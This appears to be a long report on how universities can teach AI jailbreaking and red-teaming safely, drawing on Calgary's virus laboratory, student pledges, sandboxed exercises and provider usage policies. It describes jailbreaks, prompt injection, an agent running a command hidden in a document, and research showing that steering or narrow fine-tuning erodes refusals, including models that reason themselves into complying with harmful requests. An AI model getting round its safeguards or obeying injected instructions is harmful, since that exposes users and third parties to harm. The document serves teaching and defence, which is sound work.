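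Universities could check much of this cheaply by asking graduates, two or three years later, what work they do and whether they still use what they learned. They should also survey applicants who did not get a place. There would be plenty to ask, since far more people expressed interest in Harvard's course than took it. The comparison would be imperfect because staff chose the applicants who seemed most able and committed, who might have found good jobs without the course.

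After the first experiment, Mink still believed that offensive teaching motivates students and helps them understand weaknesses, but recommended it only as a supplement to defensive teaching. Mink thought offensive experts would always be needed, for example in the police, the intelligence services and national defence, but only in small numbers. For AI courses, this would mean teaching most students a few attacks, giving them much more practice at building defences, and reserving the most advanced attack training for the few whose work will require it.

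## Choosing and binding students: admission, contracts, ethics teaching and codes of conduct

Any university that teaches attacks has to trust its students once they leave the room. Aycock and Barker, who set up Calgary's virus laboratory, argued in 2004 that a computer laboratory "which fails to address the human element cannot be considered secure". Their example was a person who is supposed to handle viruses inside the laboratory but works elsewhere, which nothing inside the laboratory can prevent.

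The argument is even stronger for AI courses, because a student who wants to try a jailbreak needs only a browser. Contracts and ethics teaching mainly aim to make students less willing to misuse what they learn, while screening mainly reduces the opportunities for people who are willing.

### Calgary's agreement

Students had to sign a legal agreement drafted by the university's lawyers before they could take the virus course. It required them to follow the laboratory's rules and handle course material properly, including their own code and printouts, and it set out who would be liable if something went wrong. Students knew about the agreement before the course began and had time to show it to their own lawyers. Anyone who refused to sign could move to another computer science course without penalty.

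Letting students leave freely makes the agreement fairer, but it probably does little to remove dangerous students. Someone who plans to misuse the course has no reason to refuse, and the students who leave are more likely to be cautious ones worried about liability. The agreement may do more for students who mean no harm but, like those in the research Pike cites, don't realise how seriously a hacking charge would disrupt their lives. Inviting students to consult a lawyer should make that risk clear to them.

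A contract also deters people only if they think someone will notice a breach. Calgary could check many of its rules because the work took place in one room, but a university would rarely find out that a student had jailbroken a chatbot at home.

### Law and ethics before access

Roughly the first 10 per cent of Calgary's course covered law, and another 10 per cent or so covered ethics. Students had to complete both parts before they could use the laboratory. The law part covered Canadian and American law, the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime and cross-border enforcement, and included a guest lecture by a practising lawyer. The ethics part started with general theories, because many computing degrees spend little time on them, and then moved on to professional codes. It included a guest speaker and a written assignment.

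Ethics teaching should come before attack practice because malicious traffic on Trabelsi's network rose each time students practised an attack. An ethics lecture a week after the lab would have come too late for some of them. Swarthmore College scheduled jailbreaks and prompt injection for 24 November 2026, and AI governance, red teaming and disclosure for 1 December. The college may discuss ethics earlier in the term, and red teaming probably makes more sense to students who have already seen a jailbreak, but a short session on permission could still come before the class on jailbreaks.

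Aycock and Barker thought a university had to remain objective, so they could not indoctrinate students with particular values, but they could teach what society expects of people who handle malware. A written assignment can test whether students understand those expectations, though not whether they will meet them.

Pike's criticism is more practical. Computing teachers usually tell students when they may share code or systems, so students get little practice at deciding for themselves. An AI course could provide that practice by having students propose a test of a real chatbot and defend it to the class before anyone runs it.

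### Two passwords to open a machine

Calgary's students worked in pairs. Both partners had to log in before they could use a laboratory machine, and both were responsible for whatever happened during the session. The arrangement used peer pressure to discourage rule-breaking and meant that deliberate misuse needed both partners. A partner might also catch an innocent mistake.

Pairing works best against rare kinds of misuse. In Alashwali's survey, 5 of 39 students agreed that they might use their skills to cause damage or loss. If a teacher paired those students at random, the chance that a given pair contained two of the five would be about 1.3 per cent (5/39 × 4/38). But 85 per cent of the students in Trabelsi's survey said they had repeated a lab outside the isolated network. At that rate, about 72 per cent of random pairs would contain two students willing to do so, with neither restraining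 the other. Friends who choose to work together probably share attitudes, so a teacher should assign the pairs.

The passwords protected only the laboratory's machines, and a student who remembered how a worm worked could write another alone at home. An AI course could require two logins for a shared account on a powerful model, but not for a model on a student's own laptop.

Staff had to follow the laboratory's rules too, and students saw Aycock give up a mobile phone at the door on every visit. Setting this example takes a teacher almost no effort. A teacher who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot without permission to get a laugh in a lecture teaches students that staff can ignore the rules.

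### What professional codes require

Calgary's students discussed professional codes, including those of AVIEN, one of the groups that had condemned their course, and EICAR, a European association for anti-virus research. Signatories to AVIEN's code, printed in Virus Bulletin in December 2001, promise not to write self-copying or destructive code unless their professional work requires it, and then only under strict controls. They also promise not to publish such code, and to share it only when absolutely necessary and keep copies no longer than they must.

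Kenneth Bechtel, who started the code, wrote that it went through at least seven revisions. AVIEN asked people to sign in front of witnesses, and its disciplinary committee decided what should happen to anyone who broke the rules. Bechtel had suggested naming violators on a public web page, but the other drafters were not keen.

EICAR (2022) requires its members to accept a much shorter code. Two of its three provisions are about exaggeration, such as exploiting people's fears or claiming that a product recognises every unknown virus. The third forbids members to publish information suited to developing malicious code, or to pass it to anyone except people who responsibly research or fight such code. The *Rules and Guidelines* of AVAR, a similar association in Asia, prohibit creating, releasing or exchanging malware except strictly for research and analysis.

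The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large international society for computing professionals, allows members to access a system only with authorisation or when the public good compels them to. The public-good exception is reasonable, but a student could easily use it to excuse attacking a company's chatbot to prove that it is unsafe.

Professional bodies can enforce their codes mainly by damaging a member's standing or ending their membership, and most students have no professional standing or membership to lose. The *VTC Code of Conduct* (2001) of Hamburg University's Virus Test Center applied similar rules to students and staff. Nobody could pass malicious code outside their project without the management's agreement, and the recipient had to be a trustworthy expert with a convincing need for it. The management had to investigate violations and hear the accused,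 and could impose penalties ranging from a warning to exclusion from the centre's work. Exclusion would be a serious loss to a student halfway through a thesis but would mean little after graduation.

### Pledges in security courses

Some security courses have their own short pledge. The University of Washington's *Security and Privacy Code of Ethics* (2008) required students to promise not to break into systems "uninvited" and not to share what they learned with anyone who had not agreed to the same code. Students who did not sign received a grade of zero.

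A post on the course's own blog, the University of Washington's *Security Review* (2009), argued that this pledge was probably unenforceable, that it did not cover anything students did before signing, and that someone who refused to sign could still attend the lectures. It added that an honest student who became a security researcher would have to ask colleagues to accept the code before discussing work with them. The post concluded that the pledge fully protected only the university's reputation and legal position.

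A pledge can help honest students by stating the limits plainly. The University of Washington (2022) required students to sign an ethics form to receive any grade above zero.

The University of Virginia's *Pledge of Ethical Behavior* (2017), for a course called Defense Against the Dark Arts, has three rules. Students may not alter other people's programs or data without consent, enter systems without authorisation, or use computing resources without authorisation. These rules cover ordinary hacking but not AI misuse. A student who steers a downloaded model into writing fraudulent emails on a personal laptop breaks none of them.

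Duke University's *Computer and Information Security Ethics Pledge* also covers accidents. A student who comes across a classmate's password must tell the instructor and the classmate, then destroy the record.

In Williams College's *CS331 Code of Ethics* (2023), the instructor promises to be a strong advocate for any student who signs the code, does the assignments in good faith and gets into trouble through a misunderstanding. This promise may encourage students to report their own mistakes. The code also explains that the college authorised many of the activities only because the instructor had vouched for the students. A student who would ignore an abstract rule might still not want to embarrass a teacher who had vouched for them.

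### What a code for an AI course would need

The University of Virginia, which also offered the Dark Arts course, has a more suitable rule in its seminar *Risks and Benefits of Generative AI and LLMs* (2023). The seminar forbids students to attack any system without its owners' permission, or to use anything they learn in ways "that could be considered harmful". Students with doubts must ask the instructor first. The ban on harmful use would cover the fraudulent emails, but it is vague, because somebody could consider almost any jailbreak harmful. A teacher would need to give examples of what is and isn't allowed.

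Other AI courses emphasise rules against academic dishonesty. The listed class policy for Northeastern University's *AI Security and Privacy*, which teaches attacks on AI models, is to strictly enforce academic integrity. A Stanford University course on AI safety refers students to the honour code, which forbids, among other things, presenting someone else's work as one's own. Rules like these would cover copying a classmate's jailbreak for an assignment, but not using it to commit fraud.

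A code for jailbreaking and steering exercises should say what students may share. Washington's ban on discussing the course with outsiders would not work in Harvard's AI safety course, which encouraged students to publish. A better rule would let students publish explanations of methods and results on harmless targets, but require permission to share prompts that work against a system in public use, dangerous model outputs, or altered models. Hamburg's conditions would be a good basis for granting permission, and AVIEN's limit on keeping copies would suit dangerous outputs.

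The code should also name the person a student must tell after finding a flaw in a real product. This should probably be the teacher, who can check the provider's disclosure rules before anyone else hears about the flaw.

It should also state that the promises continue after the course ends. The university could hardly punish a graduate for breaking them, so keeping them would then depend almost entirely on the graduate's conscience.

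### Screening applicants

AI courses already select students, as Harvard's did with its homework, but mostly for ability and interest. Chalmers' *AISec* (2026), a doctoral course on AI and security in Sweden, had at most 20 places and gave PhD students priority. Virginia's seminar required the instructor's permission, which depended on what a student could contribute. These criteria are little help in judging whether someone can be trusted, and an able student can do more harm than a weak one. Small classes do at least help a teacher get to know each student.

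According to *The Ethics of Hacking 101* (2017), a post on a Temple University class website, some teachers teach offensive skills only to students who promise to take government jobs and could qualify for a security clearance. A class website post is weak evidence that this practice exists, let alone that it is common.

Background checks would turn away many harmless people because serious misusers are probably rare. If 10 of 1,000 applicants would misuse the skill, and a check caught half of them but also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else, the university would reject five misusers and about 50 harmless applicants.

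The benefit of screening would also be smaller than it looks, because rejected misusers can learn elsewhere. In the earlier invented example, each misuser caused 10 units of harm without the course and 11 with it. Rejecting five of them would prevent only 5 of the 55 units of harm they would cause after taking the course. Screening is more worthwhile when the course teaches something people could not easily learn on their own.

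A check at admission would also miss people who become curious only after the first lab. Students are young, so their records are usually short. One of the two undergraduates in the espionage group that Anthropic described had interned at a security company, so an ordinary check might have found nothing wrong.

Requiring a security clearance would be particularly unfair to foreign students, because the United States normally grants clearances only to its citizens. Rejecting everyone with a record of minor hacking could also exclude the people who most need a legal outlet for their skills.

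Universities could keep introductory courses open and screen students only for the riskiest projects. A supervisor who has taught a student for a term knows far more about them than a background check could reveal, but may favour students who are confident or familiar. Written criteria and a right of appeal would help limit this bias.

### Groups, contests and recognition

Pike also suggests ways to use the competitions, recognition and social groups that the security professionals recommended. In some competitions, students have to present an ethical dilemma to a panel of professionals, who can tell them when their eagerness to finish a task led them to act unethically. Public scoreboards can give good students the recognition they want. At least 22 of the 206 interviewees also suggested each of three other measures: internships, attendance at professional meetings, and contact with police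 who handle computer crime.

If an AI course's scoreboard gave points for the most jailbreaks, it would encourage students to collect working attacks and perhaps try them on real products. The course would do better to give points for clear reports, useful fixes and defences that survive other students' attacks, so that students are recognised for the work it is meant to encourage.

These measures may last longer than a pledge, because a graduate can keep the same professional friends for years.

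### Whether any of this changes behaviour

Rules can only influence students who know about them. Hartley describes a 2006 survey by Saleem that found students in a security class had not read their university's computer policy. Hartley also cites Logan and Clarkson, who recommend that computer science departments consider a separate policy for each course. Students are more likely to read a page that their own teacher hands out, especially if they have to sign it, but they may still break the rules.

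Hynninen (2023), in *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, looked for signs of ethical thinking in 110 student essays from an introductory course in Finland that taught mainly through attacks. Students wrote about what they had learned and how they would use it, in response to a prompt that did not mention ethics. In the final year, Hynninen added short questions about legal and illegal uses of each tool to the weekly exercises. Explicit signs of ethical thinking included promises to test only one's own systems, and implicit signs included remarks about being more aware of attacks.

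| Year | Essays | Explicit ethical statement | Implicit only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 34 | 5 | 14 | 19 (56%) |
| 2020–21 | 24 | 7 | 10 | 17 (71%) |
| 2021–22 | 28 | 11 | 8 | 19 (68%) |
| 2022–23, with added questions | 24 | 9 | 12 | 21 (88%) |

The increase in the last year came entirely from implicit statements. Explicit statements appeared in 38 per cent of essays with the added questions, compared with 39 per cent the year before. The increase is less encouraging than it looks, because a student can be more aware of attacks without having any view on when they are wrong.

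The number of students who described attacking skills also rose, from 9 of 28 to 22 of 24, while the number who described defensive ones fell from 23 to 9. Questions about illegal uses may have drawn attention to the attacks. But the study had no control group, and the classes may have differed in other ways.

Hynninen judged that 106 of the 110 students described their skills in an ethically sound way, and concluded that the feared dangers of teaching hacking were mostly "a non-issue" for this group. That conclusion is too strong, because the essays show what students wrote for their teacher, who alone coded them. Hynninen replies that even students who write to please a teacher are making ethical choices about what to say. This is true, but those choices do not show how the same students will act when unobserved.

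The Saudi survey provides only slightly better evidence on whether pledges work, because Alashwali had no similar class without a pledge for comparison. Five students said they might cause damage or loss, but without the pledge that number could have been lower or higher.

None of these studies shows that ethics teaching or signed codes change what students do. Calgary had its safeguards independently reviewed, but the review was an expert judgement of the plan, not a measurement of its results. Aycock and Barker wrote that it would be useful to try to measure how well the nontechnical safeguards worked.

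A university could fairly easily measure whether ethics teaching and signed pledges reduce misuse. It could teach ethics to half of a class and collect their pledges before the first attack lab, then do the same with the other half a week after the lab. It could use logs like Trabelsi's to check whether the first half made fewer attacks on the university's network during that week. An AI course could give students accounts on a model, tell both halves that the university keeps logs, and count jailbreak attempts unrelated to the assignment. The count would miss attempts made on private accounts, so it would be a better measure of misuse by curious students than by those who had planned to do harm.

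## Containing the exercises: isolated laboratories, local models and harmless targets

Calgary's contract and paired logins governed students' behavior, while its laboratory was designed to keep viruses inside even if a student was careless. Aycock and Barker based the rules on those for biological laboratories, because biologists and chemists had decades of experience with dangerous substances. The comparison suits viruses better than jailbreaks, because a student can memorize a jailbreak and use it outside the laboratory.

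### Calgary's laboratory, from opening to closing

The laboratory was a brick-walled room with one door, behind two card-operated locks. Any computer science student could open the outer lock, but only people authorised for the course could open the inner one. They had to enter one at a time, each with their own card, so the system recorded everyone who came in. If the door stayed open too long, an alarm alerted campus security.

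Staff had disconnected every network port in the room. One camera covered the door and another covered the locked cabinet that held the server, and their video lines were the only cables leaving the room. Nobody could take a phone, laptop or disk past a line of brightly coloured tape on the floor. Students could print their code to look for errors, but they had to leave the printouts in the room or put them through a slot into a locked filing cabinet, which staff emptied for shredding.

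After logging in, students could run only one program, a virtual machine that simulated a second computer, and they did all their work inside it. The virtual machine used a different operating system from the real computer, and the server had a third operating system and another type of processor. A virus that escaped from the virtual machine would therefore probably have failed on the next machine it reached. Students also had to build in a mechanism that stopped their code from working outside the laboratory's machines or after December 2003. Because this mechanism was part of the code, it would have stayed with a virus that left the laboratory, although a student who wanted to remove it probably could have.

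Technical staff set up the computers, and Aycock looked for ways to misuse them before the laboratory opened. He checked the settings on every machine and took apart two chosen at random. The university told its cleaners to stay out and asked campus security to preserve evidence if anything went wrong.

An outside firm assessed the risks, and several anti-virus researchers commented on the plans, even though much of their industry had condemned the course. Aycock and Barker originally planned to let students bring disks in as long as they never took them out, but they dropped this plan after reviewers objected.

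When the last programming assignment was due, the university cancelled the students' card access. Staff then wiped the disks to a Canadian police standard and cleared the printer's memory. They stored the camera images in the department's safe with the signed agreements, in case someone needed to investigate later.

The plan for handling an escape was much weaker. Aycock and Barker admitted that it covered only computer forensics, or working out afterwards what had happened. They would have tried to warn anti-virus companies, but could not be sure of reaching the right people in time. This was a serious gap, because a worm can spread faster than anyone can investigate it. An AI course could avoid this with a single page listing whom to call, who can switch off the exercise and who can close a student's account.

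### From a locked room to a virtual network

Calgary used virtual machines as one barrier inside a locked room, but later courses could simulate a whole network and do without the room. *Virtualization based ethical educational platform for hands-on lab activities on DoS attacks* (Al Kaabi, Al Kindi and colleagues, 2016) described a system in which students at Trabelsi's university practised denial-of-service attacks on networks that existed only in software. Students got more practice, needed fewer training hours and completed more of the exercises than in traditional physical laboratories.

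These are teaching benefits and do not show that students misused the attacks less. Trabelsi's earlier laboratory was also isolated, yet students attacked the university's real network after each session. A virtual network would have had the same weakness, because students who learned an attack on it could still use that attack elsewhere.

### Which AI hazards isolation can contain

AI exercises create four main hazards, and isolation works much better against some than others.

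| Hazard | How it gets out | How much isolation helps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | A student copies or remembers it | Very little |
| Altered weights | Someone copies the file | A good deal, if the file stays on a controlled machine |
| Agents with tools | The agent acts on a real system | A great deal |
| Attacks on outside services | A student uses a private account | Only while the student is in the laboratory |

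Dangerous instructions can do harm as soon as the wrong person reads them, so an isolated laboratory is not enough to contain them. Taking away phones and printouts would stop a student from copying a long answer word for word, but the student could still remember the main idea. It is safest to design the exercise so that nobody produces such text.

Altered weights are more like a virus sample, because they sit in a file that staff can lock up and delete. But a model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. For a model like the one Morise used, with 4,096 numbers at each position, a steering vector takes up only about 8 kilobytes, so a student could email it. Deleting the vector would achieve little if the student could rebuild it from a few pairs of prompts.

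Deleting altered models is also a weak defence against a determined misuser, who can download one ready-made. It does more to prevent accidents, because a model retrained for a harmless purpose may be less safe than it looks. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes a model trained to notice when it was being steered. Without any steering, it complied with 23 per cent of a set of harmful requests, compared with 1 per cent for the original model. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that reason step by step before answering. After training on ordinary maths or coding problems, the models sometimes reasoned that they should comply with harmful requests, for example by assuming that the user had a good reason to ask.

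Deleting a model that has learned harmful behaviour is more reliable than trying to repair it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports two attempts at repair. Retraining on harmless examples reduced the behaviour more than steering did, but neither removed it completely. A student who needs a safe model for the next exercise should download a fresh copy.

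Calgary's methods are best suited to containing agents with tools. An agent that can run commands or send email may do damage that nobody intended, much as a worm might. Portland State's demonstration agent, for example, ran a command hidden in a document. The same mistake is harmless in a sandbox, a closed environment where programs can run without affecting anything outside it. As at Calgary, someone who did not build the sandbox should try to escape it before the class begins.

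Isolation can also stop students from attacking a commercial chatbot from the laboratory's own machines, but not from their own phones.

### An example assignment

Letting students attack a real hospital's appointment-booking assistant would be far too risky, but a teacher can build a reasonable imitation. It can run on a small open-weight model on the university's own computers, as Wilson's platform did.

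The patients are invented, and each record contains a random code. If the code appears in the assistant's output, the student has extracted a record. The assistant's email tool delivers only to a dummy mailbox, and its booking tool edits a copy of the database that resets after every attempt. A planned doctoral project at Oxford would have similar limits. In *Breaking the guardrails*, Rahal promises to test models for health research using only synthetic tasks, planted data and sandboxed tools, never real patient records or live clinical systems.

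Like Princeton's nonsense code, the random codes are stand-in targets that do not test whether a student can overcome a refusal the model learned in training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this limitation in *The Jailbreak Tax* by training models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as maths and biology, then trying to jailbreak them. A student who jailbreaks such a model gets only the answer to a harmless question.

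Because such questions have known answers, a teacher can also check whether the jailbroken model got them right. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and found that the models' answers were consistently less useful after a jailbreak. A teacher could therefore give some marks for getting any answer and the rest for getting a correct one. This would teach students that a model can stop refusing without becoming helpful, which they would miss if they only counted refusals.

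A program can do most of the grading by checking each output for the code or the correct answer and recording the student, the time and the result. If 40 students make 50 attempts each, this saves the teaching assistants from reading 2,000 outputs. Each student should have a different code, so that the teaching assistants can tell when someone submits a classmate's.

The grading program can keep the outputs when the target is harmless, in case students dispute a mark. If an exercise could produce dangerous text, the program should keep only the score and discard the output at once. This means nobody can later check whether the program graded the output correctly.

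Staff need a log of students' prompts to investigate misuse, but a log of successful prompts is also a collection of working attacks. The course should restrict access to the log and delete it once the deadline for appealing marks has passed, unless someone is investigating an incident. Calgary made a similar distinction when it shredded students' printouts but kept the camera images.

If students retrain a model for the assignment, staff should delete the altered weights at the end, including any backups, which they can do only on computers that the university controls. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, the course reimbursed students about $50 per group for a small project and $500 for a final one. If students spend such money on computers rented in their own names, staff cannot check what remains there. A shared university account would solve this for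 enrolled students, but not for applicants who altered a model for the entry homework and were not admitted.

### What the measures cost in realism

Each measure makes the exercise less like an attack on a system that people really use.

| Measure | What students miss |
|---|---|
| Small local model | The stronger training and filters of leading hosted models |
| Stand-in target | Practice at judging whether an answer is dangerous |
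| Synthetic data | The errors and odd cases in real records |
| Sandboxed tools | The unpredictable behaviour of outside systems |
| Logging | Some freedom to experiment without feeling watched |
| Automatic grading | Credit for subtle failures that the program was not built to recognise |
| Deletion of altered weights | The chance to re-examine the same model later |

Of these restrictions, using a small model probably limits what students learn the most, because a student who breaks one may overestimate how easy it is to break a well-defended system. A teacher could partly correct this by showing students how the same methods fared against stronger models in published tests. Advanced students could try an authorised hosted model under supervision. Rahal's project would compare open-weight models with authorised hosted ones and limit how many queries an attacker may make, which also gives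 a fairer idea of how hard each model is to break.

Synthetic data limits learning much less. A student learns nearly as much from extracting an invented patient's record as from extracting a real one, and no patient can be harmed. Sandboxing also has little effect on learning in an introductory course, where students first need to see that an agent can follow instructions in a document it reads.

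Stand-in targets are harder to justify for students who want to become professional red teamers, because looking only for a code gives them no practice at telling a dangerous answer from a useless one that sounds dangerous. Maths questions give some of this practice, since students have to check whether the answer is correct. Judging real harm also takes knowledge of the subject, and a two-week module in a computing course could hardly teach enough biology or medicine, whatever targets it used.

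### When harmless steering weakens refusal

Steering exercises can make a model easier to jailbreak even when their topic is harmless. The earlier finding that steering vectors can overlap with a model's direction for refusal came from tests on six open-weight models. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that steering towards traits with no obvious link to refusal raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by as much as 57 per cent in some cases and lowered it by as much as 50 per cent in others. The name of the trait was a poor guide to whether the rate would rise or fall.

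The degree of overlap was a much better guide, explaining at least 85 per cent of the variation in how different vectors affected one type of attack in five of the six models. The smallest model showed no clear relationship. Within a model family, steering also changed larger models more, even though they were harder to jailbreak beforehand. This is a good reason to use a small model for classroom steering.

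In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to jailbreak a model that its developer had steered to be more useful, by an outsider who could not see or change the steering. The steered models became easier to jailbreak, even though the vectors came from entirely harmless examples and one of them only encouraged the model to put its answers in a standard data format. Xiong and colleagues traced much of the effect to the first few words of an answer. A model usually begins a refusal straight away, so a push towards starting the task can make it less likely to refuse.

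The earlier example of a cheerful model can show how this happens. Its steering vector was v = (2, −1), and at a strength of 0.5 it moved the activation from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). Suppose the model's direction for refusal is r = (0, 1), so that the second number measures how inclined it is to refuse. Steering has then halved that inclination, from 1 to 0.5, although the student wanted only a warmer tone. The student can correct the vector by subtracting the part that lies along r:

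v* = v − (v·r)r = (2, −1) − (−1)(0, 1) = (2, 0)

Here v·r is calculated the same way as the warmth score. The corrected vector moves the activation to (2, 1), so the inclination to refuse stays at 1. The warmth score rises from 1 to 3, compared with a rise to 3.5 with the uncorrected vector.

Real models are less tidy, because more than one direction affects refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that subtracting the best-known direction often helped only slightly. They therefore had a program search for a better direction to remove. The search had to restore refusals of harmful requests without losing the intended effect of the steering or making the model refuse more ordinary requests. These are the average percentages of jailbreak attempts that succeeded:

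| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | Known direction removed | Searched-for direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The search brought the success rate below its original level in both Qwen models and close to it in Llama. Li and Kasneci tested only three traits, which they chose because models respond to them strongly, so the method may work less well on other traits.

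An introductory class hardly needs this correction. Students can compare how often the model refuses before and after steering, and report any change among the side effects. A program can do the comparison and record only whether the model refused, so nobody has to read the answers.

The accidental loss of safety matters most when students share their work. If a team puts a chatbot it has steered to be cheerful on a public website, the chatbot may help strangers with requests the original model would have refused. A rule requiring permission to share altered models should therefore cover steered models too, however harmless the trait.

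### Harm to the students themselves

Some red-teaming exercises can also upset the people who do them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff et al., 2025) argues that red teaming has a burden that content moderation does not. A red teamer may have to imagine being a racist or an abuser, persuade a model to produce disturbing material, and then write a report on it, whereas a content moderator reviews material that other people have made and posted online.

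Pendse and colleagues base their argument partly on evidence from other kinds of work. Actors who play disturbing characters sometimes struggle to leave the role behind. In a virtual-reality version of a famous obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated woman showed signs of stress, although they knew she did not exist. The stress was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text, which is closer to talking to a chatbot. Pendse and colleagues also cite interviews in which the most skilled red teamers felt worst about themselves.

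These comparisons show that harm is possible, but not how often it happens in a class. The closest evidence comes from South Korea. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities to make chatbots produce insulting stereotypes about people like themselves. After a 20-minute introduction, the participants had 45 minutes to attack. They judged 52 of their 82 attacks successful, so they saw a good deal of unpleasant text.

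Their distress rose sharply and they thought less of their own group afterward, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that the future would turn out badly. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop, and many felt that they were helping to protect others.

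The study had no comparison group, and any difficult 45-minute task might raise distress somewhat. The participants were also attacking their own identity, which most jailbreaking exercises do not involve. The result probably overstates the harm of an ordinary class, but it is a strong reason not to choose students to test for prejudice against their own group. A teacher might easily do this with good intentions, because people who have faced a stereotype are often better at spotting it.

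Kim and colleagues took far more precautions than most courses could. They warned applicants about offensive content and turned away seven who showed signs of trauma. Researchers trained in counselling watched for distress during the session, and participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay. Afterwards, participants did a breathing exercise, rested and were debriefed. Five people still reacted badly, so warnings and breaks are not enough to make such an exercise harmless.

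A university should be wary of copying the screening, because asking students about past trauma would be intrusive and excluding them from part of a degree would be unfair. A right to opt out protects the same students without making them explain themselves. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, list opt-outs among the possible protections, along with warnings, breaks and letting people choose topics they can tolerate. They also point out that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming task. Students have a similar problem if they lose marks for refusing, so for them the equivalent of full pay is another task worth the same credit.

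Pendse and colleagues suggest habits that help people step out of the attacker's role. A student could use a separate computer profile for the exercise, then close it and talk with classmates about how the work felt as well as which attacks succeeded. One study of content moderators found less distress among those who talked to colleagues, but no significant link between distress and using mental health services. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this result does not show that counselling is useless. A ten-minute conversation is easy to add at the end of a class.

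Students may be struggling even if nobody complains. The organisers of a large public red-teaming event in 2023 took nobody using the on-call therapists as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may avoid a therapist because of stigma or because they do not realise they need help. Support also varies among people who do this work regularly. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China, five of them university researchers, found that the burden fell disproportionately on marginalised groups, especially where organisations gave little support.

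Stand-in targets prevent most of this harm, because a student trying to extract a random code doesn't need to imagine being an abuser. Instructors preparing students for professional red teaming may still want them to experience the real work before they take a job in it. They could offer one short, optional session late in the term, after a clear warning about the content, and let each student choose the topic.

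## Law, provider terms and permission to test

Only someone with authority over a system can give permission to test it, and a teacher usually has that authority only over computers and software the university has set aside for the course. A signed class code of conduct binds the students, but it does not give them permission to attack anyone's system.

A teacher may not be able to tell from a university's AI rules whether a jailbreaking exercise is allowed. In *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the guidelines of 43 universities in 12 countries. The guidelines, collected in 2024, mentioned risks to sensitive data but were vague about which attacks count as security violations. Newer guidelines may be clearer. Until a university says otherwise, a teacher should get written approval from whoever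 runs its network.

### Three kinds of target

A downloaded open-weight model is the simplest target, because it runs on the university's own machine and nobody outside has to approve each test. The teacher still has to read the licence. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do not restrict how people use a model, but some developers write their own terms. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a family of health models and anything derived from them, forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". A class that steered one of these models to refuse less could break the terms even if nobody outside the class saw the outputs. Princeton's exercise would be less of a problem under such terms, because only the exercise forbids the nonsense code.

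The provider of a hosted model decides whether users may test its safeguards. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids "manipulating the model to contravene our policies".

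Google adds that it may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons. This is more encouraging to a teacher than anything in the other two policies, but the decision is Google's, and a class that went ahead without asking wouldn't know whether it had permission. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case to specific partners, and each covers only the approved use and conditions, so one professor's permission would not cover a colleague who borrowed the assignment.

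These rules also affect exercises that use a hosted model as the attacker. Anthropic allows people to use its models for security testing on systems they own, or with the owner's authorisation. It prohibits using them to bypass the guardrails of other companies' services. Students could therefore use Claude to attack a practice chatbot their teacher built, but not to write jailbreaks for another company's product. Anthropic also requires authorisation before anyone trains a model on Claude's outputs, which could apply to a class that used Claude to write examples for retraining a small model.

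The third kind of target is somebody else's application. Suppose a hospital invites students to test its appointment assistant, which runs on a hosted model. The hospital can let them try to reach fake patient records through its booking tool, but it can't waive the model provider's ban on jailbreaking. The class may need permission from the hospital and the model provider, and perhaps from the company that supplies the booking software. A university can give students permission to test its own assistant, but it must still check the terms of the underlying model.

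### What can happen to an account

Anthropic may warn users, or slow, suspend or end their access. OpenAI may also withdraw access, but users can appeal. According to Google's help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's use of AI products, their whole Google account, or both. A student who keeps email and coursework in that account could lose access to those too.

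Providers rely partly on automated detection, which cannot distinguish jailbreak attempts made for coursework from other attempts. A class may look more suspicious than a single user, because forty accounts sending similar attacks in the same hour resemble a coordinated campaign. If the students share a university account instead, one student's prompts could cause everyone to lose access. Anthropic also forbids people to get around a ban by using another account, so a banned student cannot borrow a classmate's login.

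Some universities run their own portals that give students access to several companies' models. OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use a model to power their features. A university that built a portal so it could log students' prompts should check which category the portal falls into.

### Computer-misuse law

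A provider can close an account for breaking its terms, but breaking them is not necessarily a crime. The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper.

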